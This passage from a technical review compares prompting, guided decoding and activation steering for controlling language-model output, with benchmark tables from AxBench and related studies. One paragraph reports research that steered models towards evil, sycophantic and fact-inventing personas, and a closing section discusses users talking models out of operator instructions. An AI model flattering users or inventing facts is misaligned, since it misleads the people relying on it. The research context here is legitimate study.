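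The instruction did not reduce fluency either. The positive texts it produced scored 7.44 for fluency, against 7.48 for the human writer and 7.10 for FUDGE. Air-Decoding scored below uncontrolled text on three of the five tasks, although Zhong and colleagues reported strong control and low perplexity for it on GPT-2.

The guided methods may have been at a disadvantage. Their attribute classifiers learned from labels made by GPT-3.5, which answered questions such as whether a text was "exciting as opposed to boring". Ashok and Póczos also chose each method's settings by looking at five outputs per setting on the sentiment task, and those settings may not suit the other tasks. Unsuitable settings can badly damage the output, as GeDi's garbled text in the 2022 test shows. The instructions may have been at a disadvantage too, because nobody had refined their wording.

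The experiment doesn't include PPLM, GeDi or contrastive prefixes. Ashok and Póczos tried ordinary prefix-tuning on sentiment but dropped it because it took a lot of compute to train and gave poor results. They could not use contrastive prefixes because they found no published code.

### Where instructions failed

Instructions worked much less well for exact lengths. The table gives the share of outputs that met each requirement when Mistral continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

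| Requirement | Instruction | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 78% | 8% |
| exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% |
| exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% |
| exactly 1 sentence | 88% | 50% |
| exactly 2 sentences | 92% | 100% |
| exactly 3 sentences | 88% | 96% |

NeuroLogic did better when the target length was two or three sentences but worse on nearly all the other tests, so the failures on word counts are not a reason to use guided decoding as tested. An ordinary program could count the words, then either cut the text or reject it and retry.

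Ashok and Póczos also report that no system ever produced exactly two verbs or exactly one noun. The program that checked the texts was probably faulty. It also found no pronouns in any of the prompted texts, which is hard to believe because they included 50 continuations of short stories. A checker that overlooks most verbs, nouns and pronouns would produce both results.

Irony was the other, milder weak point. The instruction scored 7.65 and the human writer 7.91, and adding examples lowered the instruction's score to 7.18. No guided method could be compared, because FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories and NeuroLogic had not finished one story after 24 hours.

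### Why the 2026 re-run reached the opposite conclusion

Lorandi and Belz conclude from their re-run that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. The two general-purpose models, Falcon 40B and LLaMA-2 70B, date from 2023, which limits how far the result applies to models in 2026. But their age can't explain the disagreement with Ashok and Póczos, who found that instructions did better even with models from the same year that had a tenth to a fifth of the parameters, including a smaller Falcon.

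The choice of specialised systems explains more of the difference between the two studies. DExperts is the only one in both, and it apparently ran without steering in the re-run. "Consistently" is also too strong for sentiment, where three specialised systems narrowly beat LLaMA-2 with a plain instruction and the others lost to it by a wide margin.

On topic control, LLaMA-2 is about 28 points behind the two best specialised systems. The wording of the request may matter here. Lorandi and Belz's template for Falcon produces phrases like "with World topic", which is an unclear way to request international news. Ashok and Póczos asked for text "about World events", and readers rated the results as highly as human writing. The gap was also much smaller when the re-run tested sentiment and topic together. LLaMA-2 satisfied both in 48.4% of texts, compared with 53.9% for Prior CTG, the leading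 specialised system.

The judges also differ, as Lorandi and Belz used only classifiers, which count how many texts have the intended attribute. A mildly positive sentence is more likely to be missed than an effusive one, so the count favours systems that overdo the attribute. GeDi's sentiment texts in the 2022 test may be an example, since a classifier rated them far higher than readers did. This can't matter much for LLaMA-2's sentiment score, because the gap is so small. It could matter more for topics, where the classifiers and the two leading systems were all trained on the same news collection. A general model might write about business in a way that doesn't resemble a news report, and score lower for it. Without human ratings of these texts, we don't know how large the effect is.

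Keyword inclusion was the only task on which a specialised system won outright. Lorandi and Belz asked for texts containing four given words, such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server". C-BART, a model built to insert and replace words around required keywords, included all four every time. LLaMA-2 did so in 27.6% of texts and Falcon in 28.8%. BOLT, which steers a frozen GPT-2, did no better at 26.7%. In both studies, then, the prompted models of 2023 handled tone well and exact requirements badly.

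### Adding a fixed vector to the activations

PPLM's closest relatives in current research go by the name *activation steering*. They also change a model's activations while it writes, but most of them prepare the change in advance:

$$\text{PPLM:}\quad H_t \leftarrow H_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(H_t)}{\lVert g(H_t)\rVert^{\gamma}} \qquad\qquad \text{fixed vector:}\quad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, w$$

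The left side is PPLM's update, whose gradient $g$ is recomputed several times for every token. On the right, $h_i$ is the activation vector at position $i$ in some layer, and $w$ is the same for every token and every text. Adding $w$ takes almost no compute. A common way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activation over texts without the attribute from the average over texts with it.

A classifier can supply $w$ as well. If a linear classifier reads $h$ directly and gives the attribute a probability of $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, its gradient is

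$$\nabla_h \log \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot h + b)\big)\, w$$

This always points along $w$, whatever the text. PPLM's classifier is also a single layer, but its gradient passes back through the whole network to reach the stored keys and values, so its direction keeps changing.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several such vectors against prompting and fine-tuning. The tests covered two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used 500 concepts for each of these four settings. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote those that contained the concept, and the model under test wrote the rest. Each method then had to get the model to include the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for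 each concept.

A judge, also a language model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

where $c$, $r$ and $f$ are the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing. A method therefore gains nothing from cramming in the concept if the answer stops making sense. For the vectors, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the test requests and used the best one on the other half.

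They also measured how well some methods *detect* a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning through small edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small additions to weights) | 0.615 | – |
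| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier's vector | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead came from the larger model. On the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting and LoReFT both scored 0.71. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. These results suggest that the advantage of instructions grows as models improve, though two model sizes are limited evidence of a trend.

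The classifier in the last row is the closest method in AxBench to PPLM's attribute model. It is among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. The direction that distinguishes positive from negative text evidently isn't necessarily the one that makes a model write positive text. This is only indirect evidence about PPLM, because PPLM's gradients pass through the network and adapt to the text.

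A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, each ideally matching one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench understated how well these features perform. When chosen and labelled with a supervised procedure, the features came close to LoRA's performance. That is a large improvement, though LoRA scored well below prompting in AxBench's original results.

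### Learning the vector from an instruction

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took a different approach and trained the change in activations to copy what an instruction does. They ran the same answer through a model twice, once after the bare request and once after the request plus an instruction such as one to flatter the user. Subtracting the two sets of activations shows the instruction's effect on each token. The effect was strong on some tokens and nearly absent on others, which a constant addition can't reproduce. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

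$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\, z \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; v \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the direction $z$, along with $v$ and $b$, so that the steered activations match those of the instructed model. Like PPLM, the steering adapts to each token, but it needs no gradients after training. The table gives AxBench scores for steering at layer 20 of each model, or with vectors in all layers where stated.

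| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fixed vector, difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector, trained to copy the instruction | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| The same, in all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Adaptive strength, in all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the 9-billion-parameter model, the second and third rows use the same formula and differ only in the source of the vector, yet the score nearly triples. Fixed vectors therefore scored poorly in AxBench in large part because of how researchers had computed them.

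The adaptive version beat prompting on both models, but only narrowly on the larger one. On the smaller one, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. It was also trained on answers written by a stronger model, an advantage the prompting baseline lacked.

Heyman and Vandeputte next steered three models towards unwanted personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to inventing facts) and compared the methods at equal coherence. The adaptive version scored 83.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting. On the two Llama models, the scores differed by about one point.

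Formatting instructions gave the most useful result. The table shows how often four models followed them when given the instruction in the prompt, a single-layer adaptive vector in its place, or both.

| Model | Instruction | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% |

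Steering was a poor substitute for plain instructions on three of the four models, partly because one vector can't represent a detail such as "two sections" or "three sections". When used alongside instructions, it added 7 to 24 points. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points, with the largest drop on Mistral, which also gained the most. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) pursues the same aim by modifying the key-value cache, as PPLM did. Its method, DIRECTER, strengthens the model's response to an instruction and adjusts the strength at every step to avoid spoiling the text.

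Wang and Sha (2024) combine two older methods, PPLM and prefix-tuning, in *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting*. They use a classifier's gradients to update a prefix three to five times before each token, leaving the rest of the cache unchanged. The method still needs backward passes, as PPLM does. They also fine-tune part of the language model to respond to the changing prefix, so the base model is no longer frozen.

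### The case for steering and the case for asking

Users can adjust the strength of a steering method with a number. Experiments confirm that this works, but the right strength is hard to find. In AxBench, every increase in strength made the answers less relevant to the request. In *FreeCtrl*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that on GPT-2 a strength of 1 failed to produce political text and a strength of 5 damaged it, although 5 worked well for sport. Their method therefore readjusts the strength after each token. An instruction can also specify a degree, such as "slightly" or "extremely" cheerful text. AxBench didn't test prompts with such degrees, so it doesn't show whether steering or prompting gives finer control.

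Steering methods may also have an advantage for attributes that are easier to show than to describe, such as a particular columnist's tone, because a prefix or vector can be learned from samples alone. AxBench can't test this advantage because each of its concepts starts as a written description, which suits prompting. Prompts can include samples too, and in Ashok and Póczos's experiments two examples helped in some cases and hurt in others. But those tasks all had simple names, so the examples had little to add.

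Instructions are simpler because they need no training data and no access to the model's internals. To get such data, Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 responses per persona and then filtered out the unsuccessful ones. Guided decoding was far slower than prompting in Ashok and Póczos's irony test, but a fixed vector adds less computation than an instruction, which takes up cache space throughout generation. Human readers found prompted text more fluent than text from guided decoding, but in these comparisons only language models have judged text produced with the newer vectors.

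The remaining argument for steering methods concerns control that users can't undo. Liang and colleagues distinguish explicit control, where a user asks for a style, from implicit control, where the text must meet an unstated standard. For example, a customer-service assistant should stay friendly even when a customer tells it to be rude. The operator's instruction and the customer's message sit in the same context, so one can weaken the effect of the other. A vector added at every token does not depend on which of them the model obeys, although it might still be too weak to prevail. A learned prefix is more vulnerable because its share of attention shrinks as the conversation grows.

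Wu and colleagues mention attempts to talk models out of their instructions as a weakness of prompting, and Heyman and Vandeputte give resistance to such attempts as a reason to prefer activation steering. Neither comparison measured this resistance, since the test requests were ordinary questions that didn't argue against the attribute.
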